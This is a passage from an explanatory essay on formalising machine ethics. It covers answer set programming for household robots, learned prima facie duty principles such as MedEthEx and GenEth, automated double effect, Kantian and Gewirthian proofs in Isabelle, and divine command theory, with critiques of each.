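A program called a solver then computes the answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that fit all the rules. If the program lists *a* as a prayer mat and *b* as a doormat, the solver concludes that driving onto *a* is forbidden and driving onto *b* is permitted. The robot that halted at the front door because it couldn't prove that it was allowed to cross a doormat can now continue. Adding the fact emergency(a) removes the prohibition, so the robot may cross the prayer mat.

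We can write the contradictory orders as rules that block each other:

- vacuum ← order_to_vacuum, not refrain
- refrain ← order_to_refrain, not vacuum

This program has two answer sets. The robot vacuums in one and refrains in the other, and it doesn't break a window in either. The programmer can also add a constraint, which is a rule with nothing to the left of the arrow. For example, "← vacuum, baby_asleep" rules out any answer set in which the robot vacuums while the baby is asleep. If the baby is asleep, only the answer set in which the robot refrains is left. If the constraints rule out every answer set, the robot gets no verdict.

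Answer set programming is probably the most practical of these tools for a small household code, but it can be dangerous. The program treats "not emergency(a)" as true whenever it can't derive an emergency, so if the camera is facing the wrong way, it won't treat the collapsed person as an emergency. The second mat rule also permits anything nobody thought to forbid. Designers have to think of each exception beforehand, and the designers of an eldercare robot can't do that.

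### Ross's duties and the medication robot

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, each binding unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. For example, preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a trivial promise. This fits ordinary moral thinking better than a fixed ranking does, but Ross relied on judgement, and a machine needs a procedure for weighing duties.

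The Andersons used inductive logic programming to learn the procedure from cases that ethicists had already decided. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested this in a medical adviser called MedEthEx, on a type of dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations of them. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

Anderson and Anderson later put such a principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and e-mails an overseer, usually a doctor, if they keep refusing. The robot balances the duties to prevent harm, secure the medicine's benefit, and respect the patient's autonomy. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit expected, and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses these figures to update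 its scores as time passes. Under the learned principle, a robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

The example below illustrates this with invented scores from −2 (severe violation) to 2 (full satisfaction). Each triple lists the scores for preventing harm, securing benefit and respecting autonomy, in that order.

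| Refused medicine | Accept the refusal | Remind again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild painkiller | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | Accept |
| Strong painkiller | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | Remind |
| Heart drug, one hour late | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | Accept |
| Heart drug, four hours late | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | Remind |

For the heart drug, the doctor has entered 2 for both the maximum harm and the maximum benefit, with the full harm and the full loss of benefit both arriving after eight hours. If both grow evenly and the robot ignores fractions, each is 0 after one hour and 1 after four. At four hours the robot reminds the patient, because accepting the refusal would fail to prevent harm. It also gives a reminder for the strong painkiller, because losing so much relief is a severe violation even without any harm. The principle as the Andersons state it uses thresholds, so any preventable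 harm justifies a reminder, however much the reminder intrudes on the patient. Dyoub and colleagues instead describe these systems as choosing the option with the greatest weighted sum of scores.

The main objection is that the moral judgement is made when the scores are assigned. With the mild painkiller, the doctor treated headache relief as a benefit, so its loss scores −1 for benefit and the robot accepts the refusal. If the doctor had treated the headache as a harm, accepting the refusal would have scored −1 for preventing harm, and the robot would have reminded the patient, even though the headache and the principle were the same.

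*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that learns principles in dialogue with ethicists. The program compares two actions by calculating how much better or worse one scores than the other on each duty, then looks for thresholds on these differences. It starts with a principle so weak that it accepts every verdict, right or wrong. It then raises the thresholds until the principle accepts no wrong verdicts, adding an alternative clause whenever this excludes a right one.

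Their example is a car that may take control from its driver. The car has duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. After four cases, the learned principle prefers an action to its rival if any of these conditions holds:

- it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane;
- it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing collisions;
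- it scores at most 1 point lower on staying in lane, at most 1 point lower on autonomy and at most 3 points lower on preventing harm.

In another case from the paper, a person is standing in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. Taking control scores −1 for autonomy and 1 for preventing harm, and leaving the driver in control scores 1 and −1. All the other scores are 0. Leaving the driver in control is therefore 2 points better on autonomy, 2 points worse on preventing harm and equal on lane-keeping, so it meets the last condition. Taking control meets none of the conditions, so the four-case principle would leave the driver in control and let the car hit the pedestrian.

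The ethicists' verdict in this case is to take control, so GenEth has to revise the principle once it receives the case. But the error comes at least as much from the scores as from the principle. In another of the paper's cases, a lone driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind, and the harm scores are 2 and −2, twice as large as in the pedestrian case. The pedestrian case also scores 0 for preventing a collision, whichever action the car takes. If its harm scores had matched those in the hay bale case, and hitting a pedestrian had counted as a collision, the car would have taken control under the four-case principle.

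GenEth has a partial remedy for bad scores. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or widen the scale. Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Both measures help people find bad scores, but a person still has to work out the right ones.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to satisfice expected welfare, meaning to bring about enough of it. That would end conflicts between duties, but designers would have to measure headaches and autonomy on a single scale of welfare, which seems no easier than scoring them separately.

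### The doctrine of double effect

Sometimes a single act does both good and harm. If a robot gives a patient morphine, the drug may relieve the pain and also slow the patient's breathing. The doctrine of double effect is a traditional answer to the question of when such acts are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that you may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that you don't intend his death and use no more force than you need. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

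- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. The doctrine permits only the tactical bombing. A formula that represents only the bombing and the deaths can't distinguish the two cases, so the logic has to represent what each agent intends, what each believes will happen, and which effect causes which.

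An ordinary predicate can't properly represent belief or knowledge. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is. First-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, so we can derive the contradiction that the detective both knows and doesn't know that Moe is the killer. A logic for belief and knowledge needs operators that block this substitution.

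Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic built on the event calculus. The event calculus represents how events start and stop states of affairs over time. For instance, throwing a switch starts the state "the trolley is on track 2". The deontic cognitive version adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ. It also has a conditional obligation operator, O(a, t, σ, φ), which means that in situation σ agent *a* ought at time *t* to bring about φ. These operators get their meaning from rules of inference rather than possible worlds.

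In their encoding an act passes if:

1. it is not forbidden;
2. the good it does, minus the harm, exceeds a chosen threshold within a chosen period;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect, and the prover can't prove that it intends a bad one;
4. no bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also state the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but leave it out of the program because it needs reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to compute.

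To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, we delete every formula that mentions the objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means to it. For example, if a thrown stone breaks a window, deleting the formulas that mention the stone leaves the window whole, so throwing the stone was a means to breaking it.

### Two trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people who can't move. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it, which will kill him. Each death has a value of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. The programmers told the agent that it ought to save the two people, and the prover derived that the agent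 intends to save them.

The program classified the switch as permissible and the push as impermissible, as most people do. The two acts differed only on condition 4. If we delete the third person, the two people still survive in the switch case, but nothing stops the trolley in the push case. Simulating each act took about a second. Checking conditions 1 and 3 took 0.57 seconds for the two cases together, and checking condition 4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

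These times are encouraging, but the cases had only 39 and 38 formulas, far fewer than the four million that Bringsjord and colleagues allowed for a full code. A proof search in first-order logic may also never end. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, were still sketching an algorithm to help automate proofs in the calculus. The encoding also cannot represent uncertainty, so the agent always treats the trolley's path as certain.

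A fast proof doesn't show that double effect is the right doctrine. *Embedded ethics some technical and ethical challenges* formalises several ethical frameworks, including double effect, and applies them to an invented dilemma about a drone. Their judgements differ, so a designer who encodes one of them has already made an ethical choice.

### Calling a means a side effect

The best-known difficulty for double effect is that an agent can redescribe a means as a side effect. A man who pushes someone in front of the trolley could say, "I only wanted his body to stop the trolley. I'd be glad if he survived." Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death is so close to the means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends it.

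In the simulation this excuse satisfies condition 3. The agent's only derived intention is to save the two people, so the prover can't prove that it intends the third person's death. Condition 4 still forbids the push, because it depends on which objects the plan needs, not on how the agent describes its aims. The philosopher Warren Quinn similarly thought the doctrine should single out harm that comes to people because the agent deliberately involves them in its plan, even if the harm itself is of no use. But Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, allows harm as a means if the agent doesn't intend it. A program that dropped condition 4 for that reason would permit the push.

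But the programmer can reintroduce the excuse by choosing different names. Suppose the programmer names the man P3 and his body *b*, and writes axioms under which *b* is heavy, the agent pushes *b* onto the track, and a heavy object stops a trolley. If we delete every formula that mentions P3, including the one that records his death, *b* is still on the track and the trolley still stops. The test now classifies his death as a side effect, and the program permits the push.

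Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a version for ordinary planning programs, which represent each action by its preconditions and effects. In this version, a harm is a means if some action in the plan has it as a precondition and a later action produces the good effect. Pushing the man is a one-action plan, and his death isn't a precondition of any action in it. The planner would therefore classify his death as a side effect, so the excuse works without any renaming.

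The original test can also wrongly forbid an action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that it becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object, and in medicine they usually do. Suppose the morphine first slows a patient's breathing and then relieves her pain. Both effects involve the patient, so deleting every formula about her also deletes the pain relief. The slowed breathing would then count as a means and the test would forbid the dose, although the doctrine permits pain relief with a foreseen risk in textbook cases like this one.

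A better test for means would still depend on getting the agent's intentions right. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An observer who sees only the cars' movements can't tell them apart, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that verifying a system requires access to its intentions and prohibitions. They point out that asking a system to state its intentions means relying on its honesty. This access matters for condition 3, because a car with no recorded intention to kill dogs passes that part of the test by default.

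A programmer who writes intentions down by hand may already have been influenced by a moral judgement of the act. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one person diverts a trolley from a rare wildflower onto a workman, and another diverts it from five people onto one. Many people may be inclined to say that the first intended the death and the second merely foresaw it. A programmer with the same inclination would record a bad intention only for the first, and the prover would then confirm the programmer's original judgement.

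## Deriving duties from a general moral principle

In the systems described so far, people supplied most of the moral judgement, rule by rule or case by case. A more ambitious plan is to encode one general principle and have the machine derive duties from it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) gives two reasons for trying this. People can't list all their moral intuitions in advance, and most encoded rules ignore the agent's purpose. For example, a rule against harming people forbids surgery until someone adds an exception.

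### Kant's universal-law test

The general principle usually chosen is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which he stated in several versions. According to the formula of universal law, you should act only on a maxim that you could also will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, and it specifies an act, its circumstances and its purpose, for example "when I'm short of cash, I'll falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money". To test a maxim, you imagine a world in which everyone acts on it and ask whether you can will both that world and your own maxim without contradiction, regardless of whether you would enjoy living there.

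Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act would be impossible once everyone did it. If everyone short of cash made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, and nobody could make even a false promise. This reading has trouble with acts that don't depend on a practice. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) repeats an example from the literature in which a mother kills her crying children to get some sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this, so her maxim passes on the logical reading.

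On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. False promises would get nobody any money, because lenders wouldn't believe them. A mother who kills her noisy child so that she can sleep needs to be alive to sleep, but if all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her. Singh and Olson both encode this reading.

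Suppose the cleaning robot's maxim is "when a prayer mat is in my way, I'll drive over it to finish sooner". If every robot did this, they would all still finish sooner, so the maxim passes. The maxim "when my owner's instructions slow me down, I'll ignore them to finish sooner" probably fails, because people would stop using such robots. So the robot has a duty to keep off the mat, but only because its owner told it to, and it would have the same duty to keep off a doormat if told to.

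Another of Kant's formulas is that we must treat people never merely as means but also as ends. Lindner and Bentzen formalised it in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) and implemented it in a software library called HERA. They take its core to be that everyone an action affects must be part of the action's goal, and they consider two readings of "treating someone as a means". On their view, driving over the mat seems to be wrong, since it affects the person who prays there, who is not part of the robot's goal. But someone has to specify who is affected, and Olson objects that the notion of being affected is informal and subjective.

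### Early doubts and a first formalisation

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of both formulas in 1976. According to Singh, Kroy's version of the universal law means that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. This rules out making an exception of yourself, but Kroy's version doesn't represent maxims, so it can't distinguish a surgeon's cut from an attacker's.

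In the early paper *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Thomas Powers doubted that a consistency test would be enough, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The maxim "I'll make a false promise to get money" yields a contradiction only when we add facts about lenders and trust, and most such facts have exceptions. Powers therefore thought that the reasoning might have to be non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can cancel an old conclusion.

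Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways the categorical imperative might work. It might be a simple consistency check that deduces actions from facts, it might need commonsense reasoning with defaults, or it might resemble belief revision, in which an agent adjusts its commitments as a whole to keep them coherent. Most later systems used the consistency check, and their designers added the facts by hand.

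A machine may also be unable to have maxims, since Kant thought of them as principles that a rational will adopts. Sanwoolu, of the University of Kansas, replies that an AI system can conform to Kantian principles without being a moral agent in Kant's sense. Such a system could meet the standard of conformity and perhaps that of derivation, but not that of attitude.

### Singh's system

Singh built her system in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs and can also search for them. She started from Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation, which Benzmüller and colleagues had already programmed into Isabelle, and added about 100 lines of code. A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. The definitions for an agent *s* are:

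- **Willing:** *s* wills M if C → A(s) is true in every world. Whenever the circumstances hold, *s* does the act.
- **Effectiveness:** M is effective for *s* if, in every world, G is true exactly when *s* wills M.
- **Failure to universalise:** M is not universalisable if it is not effective for *s* when everyone wills it.

Kant's principle then becomes an axiom: if a maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited.

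This axiom was inconsistent when it covered badly formed maxims, such as "when I eat breakfast, I'll eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh restricted it to maxims whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. She considers this a small philosophical discovery, because a badly formed maxim can't guide anyone's action. Isabelle's countermodel finder, Nitpick, confirmed that the restricted axiom is consistent with the base logic but doesn't follow from it.

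Singh used the system on two old problems for Kantians. One is whether a ban on lying also bans jokes. In her encoding, both liars and jokers knowingly utter a falsehood, but only the liar's goal requires someone to believe it. She adds the assumption that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. The liar's goal would therefore fail if everyone acted on the liar's maxim, so the maxim is prohibited. She also used Isabelle to prove that joking is permissible.

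In the other problem, a murderer comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Critics say that Kant's test forbids you to lie, because murderers would stop believing such answers if everyone lied to them. Korsgaard answers that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so your maxim is to lie to a liar. Even if everyone followed that maxim, he would still believe you, because he doesn't think you know he is a murderer. Singh encoded Korsgaard's assumptions and used Isabelle to prove from them that the lie is permissible.

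These permissions don't show that the maxims passed Kant's test. The axiom states only when a maxim is prohibited, and the joking proof doesn't use it. The murderer proof lists six assumptions but uses only two: that the murderer's own maxim is well formed, and that he is at the door. Singh notes in the code that the assumptions about belief are too weak to produce a prohibition and are not used, so the proof reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without her argument.

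The definition of a well-formed maxim causes a worse problem, which Singh doesn't discuss. As printed, it requires ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) to be true in every world. Both are true only where C is true and G and A(s) are false, so in a well-formed maxim the circumstances always hold, the agent never does the act, and the goal never comes about. Such an agent doesn't will the maxim, so it is false that everyone wills it. "If everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then automatically true, because its first part is false. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including one of helping a neighbour. Nitpick's counterexample in the base logic has the same form, with true circumstances and a false act and goal.

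A better condition would require only that the circumstances sometimes occur without the act, and sometimes without the goal. Willing would also have to be relative to a world, as it appears to be in the code for the lying proof. Otherwise, someone who omits the act in even one world where the circumstances occur still wouldn't will the maxim as defined. With both changes, the argument about lying would work for the reason Singh gives, but the consistency checks would need rerunning.

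Singh also wrote eight tests based on the Kantian literature and moral intuition. Her system passed all eight, and the base logic passed none. Kroy's formalisation passed two, which check that the principle adds something to the base logic and that obligations apply to everyone alike. Singh chose the tests herself and used them while developing her system, so it isn't surprising that it passed them all. Three of the tests check whether the system can prohibit acts that can't be universalised, acts that depend on a convention, and natural acts such as killing. None checks whether it permits a harmless maxim, so an axiom that prohibits everything could pass all three.

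A proof assistant also can't show which reading of Kant is right. In *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, Diekmann (2023) models what he calls a personal interpretation of the categorical imperative, and Isabelle checks all of his proofs too.

### Olson's false-promise proof

Olson's system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, represents causes and willing directly. A maxim is a pair of an act and a purpose. Olson leaves out the circumstances because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. These rules do most of the work:

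- **R1:** if an act causes a result, then doing the act implies the result.
- **R2:** if you will *p*, you don't will ¬p.
- **R3:** if p → q, then willing *p* implies willing *q*.
- **R5:** acting on a maxim implies doing the act and willing the purpose.
- **R6:** acting on a maxim implies that the act causes the purpose.

In Olson's main example, Karli considers making her friend Jan a false promise of repayment to get money for travel. A procedure turns her maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables: everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The program also needs three background facts:

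- **Demand:** someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **Belief:** promising to repay gets you travel money only if the other person believes the promise.
- **Trust:** people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof supposes that Karli wills both the law and her maxim, and looks for a contradiction.

1. Karli wills the universal law (supposition).
2. Karli wills to act on her maxim (supposition).
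3. She wills that someone makes a false promise (from 1, with R3 and the demand fact).
4. She wills that nobody believes promises to repay (from 3, with R3 and the trust fact).
5. She wills that her false promise doesn't get her the money (from 4, with R3 and the belief fact).
6. She wills that her false promise does get her the money (from 2, with R3 and R6).
7. She doesn't will what line 5 attributes to her (from 6, with R2), which is a contradiction.

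Her maxim is therefore impermissible. None of the background facts is a moral rule, which Olson takes as evidence that the logic can derive norms without built-in moral intuitions.

But the facts about belief and trust already produce the contradiction without the universal law, so the proof doesn't depend on Kant's question about what would happen if everyone made false promises. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise and it gets her the money. The belief fact implies that Jan believes her, and the trust fact implies that nobody makes false promises, so Karli doesn't either. So even one successful false promise is impossible in the world the facts describe. In the real world such promises sometimes work, which is why they tempt people.

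Olson acknowledges, following Powers, that promising survives occasional abuse and that "all" and "some" are too coarse to express this, so the logic needs quantifiers such as "most". If the trust fact becomes "people don't believe promises to repay if most of those who want travel money make false ones", Karli's maxim is consistent on its own, and the contradiction appears only when everyone acts on it. This version is much closer to Kant's argument, but it depends on an empirical claim about how much lying it takes to destroy trust.

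Universalising does matter in Olson's murder example. Karli plans to kill Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely. The background facts are that killing a rival secures the job only if nobody kills you, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person kills Karli, so her plan fails. Without the law, nothing in the facts prevents her plan from working. A weakness of this proof is that it needs someone else with a matching purpose, since otherwise the universal law would require nothing of anyone but the murderer.

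Olson also considers the maxim of never helping anyone, to have more leisure. If everyone did this, nobody would help Karli, and a background fact in the logic is that nobody can live without help. The logic also has a rule that only the living can will anything, so Karli wills both that she is alive and that she isn't. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will, and it gives her a duty to help some people sometimes. But an act is obligatory in this logic if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible, so the formula Olson derives oddly makes it Karli's duty to help someone *in order to have leisure time*.

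### A contradiction in the rule for willing

Rule R3 has a problem that Olson's paper doesn't discuss. The proof applies the rule to contingent facts, such as the fact about trust, and not only to logical truths. If this is allowed, anyone who wills something that isn't yet true ends up willing its opposite. Let *h* stand for "Karli has travel money".

1. ¬h (a fact, since she doesn't have the money yet)
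2. h → ¬h (from 1, because a conditional is true whenever its second part is true)
3. If Karli wills *h*, she wills ¬h (R3, from 2)
4. Karli wills *h* (her purpose)
5. Karli wills ¬h (modus ponens, from 3 and 4)
6. Karli doesn't will ¬h (R2, from 4)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, and the contradiction doesn't depend on promises or universal laws. The demand fact has the same effect, because the description of the world is already inconsistent if the other person wills to have travel money but doesn't have it.

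Every test of a maxim whose purpose the agent hasn't achieved produces a contradiction. By R5, R6 and R1, acting on a maxim implies that its purpose comes about, so by R3 anyone who wills the maxim wills the purpose. By the steps above, the maxim is then impermissible. Olson claims that the logic permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save her life, but with R3 as it is used in the proofs, the surgeon's maxim is impermissible if the patient is still in danger.

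We can repair this by applying R3 only to necessary implications, those that the logic can prove without any facts about the world. Since h → ¬h holds only because Karli happens to have no money, line 3 no longer follows. But the false-promise proof also relied on contingent facts, so we have to include those facts in the world that Karli wills. The test is then whether she can will a single world in which the law, her maxim and the background facts are all true. Olson's three verdicts still follow.

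Someone now has to decide which facts belong in that world. General truths about trust and lending belong there, but "Karli has no travel money" must be left out because her maxim is supposed to change that fact. A program that included every available fact would again forbid every maxim whose purpose had not yet been achieved.

Olson defines a maxim as permissible if the program can't derive a contradiction from willing both the maxim and its law. A robot that knows nothing about trust would therefore conclude that it may make false promises. Bringsjord and colleagues' design is safer here because their robot stops when facts are missing instead of going ahead. There is also no general procedure for proving that a contradiction can't be derived, so a robot that ran out of time would have to treat the maxim as unresolved. Even with complete facts, the verdict depends on how someone has described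 the act.

### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

Other philosophers have tried to derive moral principles from what it means to act for reasons. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) treat every action as based on a reason, which gives the action a conditional form that suits machine instructions. They derive ethical principles from the formal properties an agent's reasons must have to be coherent.

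Alan Gewirth's argument is more ambitious, because it claims that anyone who acts at all must accept that everyone has certain rights. In outline:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, meaning that others ought not to interfere.
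6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. He held that an agent who denies it contradicts himself, and philosophers have argued over this for decades. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) rebuilt his argument in Isabelle to check whether it is valid.

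The formalization requires several logics. Carmo and Jones's logic handles obligation and possibility. Because the argument proceeds from the viewpoint of an "I", the formalization also uses David Kaplan's logic of words whose reference depends on the speaker. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker could have been elsewhere. The formalization must also quantify over purposes and properties, for instance to express that freedom is necessary for *any* purpose. It defines all of this inside higher-order logic, which Isabelle already supports.

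Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows, and it checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. As Gewirth had claimed, the step from "I" to everyone uses only the logical rule that whatever you prove about an arbitrary individual holds for all individuals. But the proof needed premises that he hadn't stated, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) document in the code of *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*.

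| Conclusion | Premise that supports it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| My purpose is good for me | Whoever acts on a purpose regards it as good | Gewirth |
| My freedom and well-being are good for me | Whatever I need for a good purpose is good for me | Gewirth |
| They are good for me from every standpoint | Being an agent is an essential property | Added |
| I ought to have them | Whatever is possible and good for an agent from every standpoint ought to be realised | Added |
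| It ought to be possible for me to have them | If something ought to be, it ought to be possible | Added |
| Nobody ought to interfere with them | Someone interferes with a thing exactly when it isn't possible | Added |

They also added the assumption that every agent could have or lack freedom and well-being, since in Carmo and Jones's logic nothing impossible or unavoidable can be obligatory. Nitpick found a model of all the axioms, so they don't contradict one another. The model has two worlds and only one individual, so it includes no one else against whom that individual could claim a right.

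The premise that moves from "good" to "ought" is probably the most disputable. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest premise they could find that makes the proof work, and they call the resulting obligation instrumental, meaning "if you want the end, you ought to pursue the means". A selfish agent could accept this and say, "I ought to protect my freedom, because I need it", while denying that anyone else ought to care. The hardest step in Gewirth's argument is getting from this instrumental obligation to a duty on other people.

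The formal proof doesn't show how to make that step, because its obligation operator doesn't specify an agent. "I ought to secure my freedom" and "others ought to leave me free" both become "it ought to be that I am free". The selfish agent accepts the formula in the first sense, and the proof then uses it in the second. A logic with the operator "this agent ought to see to it that" would distinguish the two, and the proof would then need another premise to connect them. Someone who rejects Gewirth's argument would reject that premise.

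The premise about interference also has the strange consequence that if a flood makes my well-being impossible, someone has interfered with it. The premise makes "nobody interferes with my well-being" equivalent to "my well-being is possible", so the claim right amounts to an obligation that I be able to have freedom and well-being, which is much broader than a right to be left alone. When Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried a weaker version of this premise, the automatic tools could neither prove the argument nor refute it.

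In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's combined logic, violating the right by interfering with an agent's freedom would also make unrelated acts obligatory, although they describe the logic as immune to the known paradoxes about broken duties. The problem arises because the logic includes both conditions behind Kjos-Hanssen's fence example.

András Kornai has proposed using Gewirth's principle to limit the behaviour of artificial general intelligence. Such a machine would recognise itself and humans as agents, and would have to respect everyone's rights or contradict itself. But the premises of a valid proof can still be disputed. A machine could stay consistent by rejecting the premise linking "good" to "ought", as many human readers of Gewirth would. To prevent this, its designers would have to build the premise in, thereby supplying the moral judgement themselves.

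## Encoding commands from a religious source

Kant and Gewirth tried to derive duties from reason alone, but many people take theirs from scripture. Suppose a household that keeps the Sabbath wants its robot not to switch on lamps that day. The programmer has three things to encode:

- **Content:** what the command requires, here that the robot switches on no lamps.
- **Authority:** why the command binds anyone, for example because God gave it.
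- **Interpretation:** how to get from the words to the content. The Bible forbids lighting a fire on the Sabbath, so somebody has to decide whether an electric lamp counts as a fire.

A robot that has only the content of the command could leave the lamps alone for years, but it couldn't work out what to do about the oven or whether the household is entitled to change the rule.

### From command to duty

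All versions of divine command theory hold that moral obligations ultimately depend on God, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*. Its critics include Plato and J. L. Mackie, and its defenders include Thomas Aquinas and Philip Quinn. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor applied the theory to robots in a chapter of *Robot Ethics* (MIT Press, 2012). They used Chisholm's relation of requirement and Quinn's axioms linking God's commands to moral obligations.

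This simplified version shows how the two ideas can fit together. It doesn't reproduce anyone's published axioms. Let C*q* mean "God commands that *q*", and let R(*p*, *q*) mean "the fact that *p* requires *q*".

1. R(C*q*, *q*): God's commanding something requires it.
2. If *p* is true and requires *q*, and no other fact cancels this requirement, then O*q*.
3. No fact cancels a requirement that comes from God's command.

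Together these give C*q* → O*q*, so whatever God commands is obligatory. The relation R is useful because it records where a duty comes from. The household's request also obliges the robot to leave the lamps alone, but an emergency could cancel that duty, whereas line 3 prevents God's command from being cancelled.

Line 3 looks too strong for this household, because Jewish law lets danger to life override the Sabbath. A programmer could weaken the line, but keeping it and putting the exception into the content of the command would be more faithful to the tradition. God's command would then be "light no fire unless a life is in danger".

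A stricter theory adds the converse, O*q* → C*q*, so that nothing is obligatory unless God commands it. In standard deontic logic every tautology is obligatory, which leads to the odd result that God commands that the lamp be on or off. Whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, so if God commands someone to post a letter, God also commands that person to post it or burn it. Keeping only the one-way link from command to duty avoids both results.

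Nevins (2019), writing about artificial intelligence and Jewish law, remarked that the chapter in *Robot Ethics* contains no evident religious reasoning. The same is true of the simplified version above, since every proof would remain valid if C meant "the manufacturer commands".

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. The corresponding question about duty is whether God commands acts because they are right, or whether they are right because God commands them. In a logic program, where rules run in one direction, this becomes a choice between two rules:

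- obligatory(P) ← commanded(P)
- commanded(P) ← obligatory(P)

If the rule derives duties from commands, the program turns every command the programmer enters, however cruel, into a duty. If it instead derives commands from duties, the programmer has to get the duties from somewhere else, so scripture adds nothing to what the machine ought to do.

The formula C*p* → O*p* doesn't settle whether God's commands make acts right. People who think that rightness comes first can accept it too, since they usually also think that God commands only what is right. They can then use the contrapositive to conclude that if an act is clearly not obligatory, God didn't command it, whatever somebody claims. The two sides disagree about which fact explains the other, and ordinary logics have no connective for "because". A designer still has to decide whether the machine takes the commands as given and derives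 the duties, or takes some duties as given and uses them to check the commands.

### Mīmāṃsā: a logic taken from rules of interpretation

Mīmāṃsā is a school of Indian philosophy that flourished from the last centuries BCE to the twentieth century. Its authors interpreted the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts of what people now call Hinduism. They assumed that the Vedas never contradict themselves, and they developed general principles, called *nyāyas*, for explaining apparent contradictions. *Understanding Prescriptive Texts* classifies these principles as hermeneutic, linguistic or deontic.

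Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues (2015), in *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic*, built a logic called bMDL from the deontic principles. It uses conditional obligation, because a Vedic prescription identifies the people it addresses by a desire, as in "whoever wants rain should perform this rite". It also uses the operator □, meaning "necessarily". Its axioms come from these principles:

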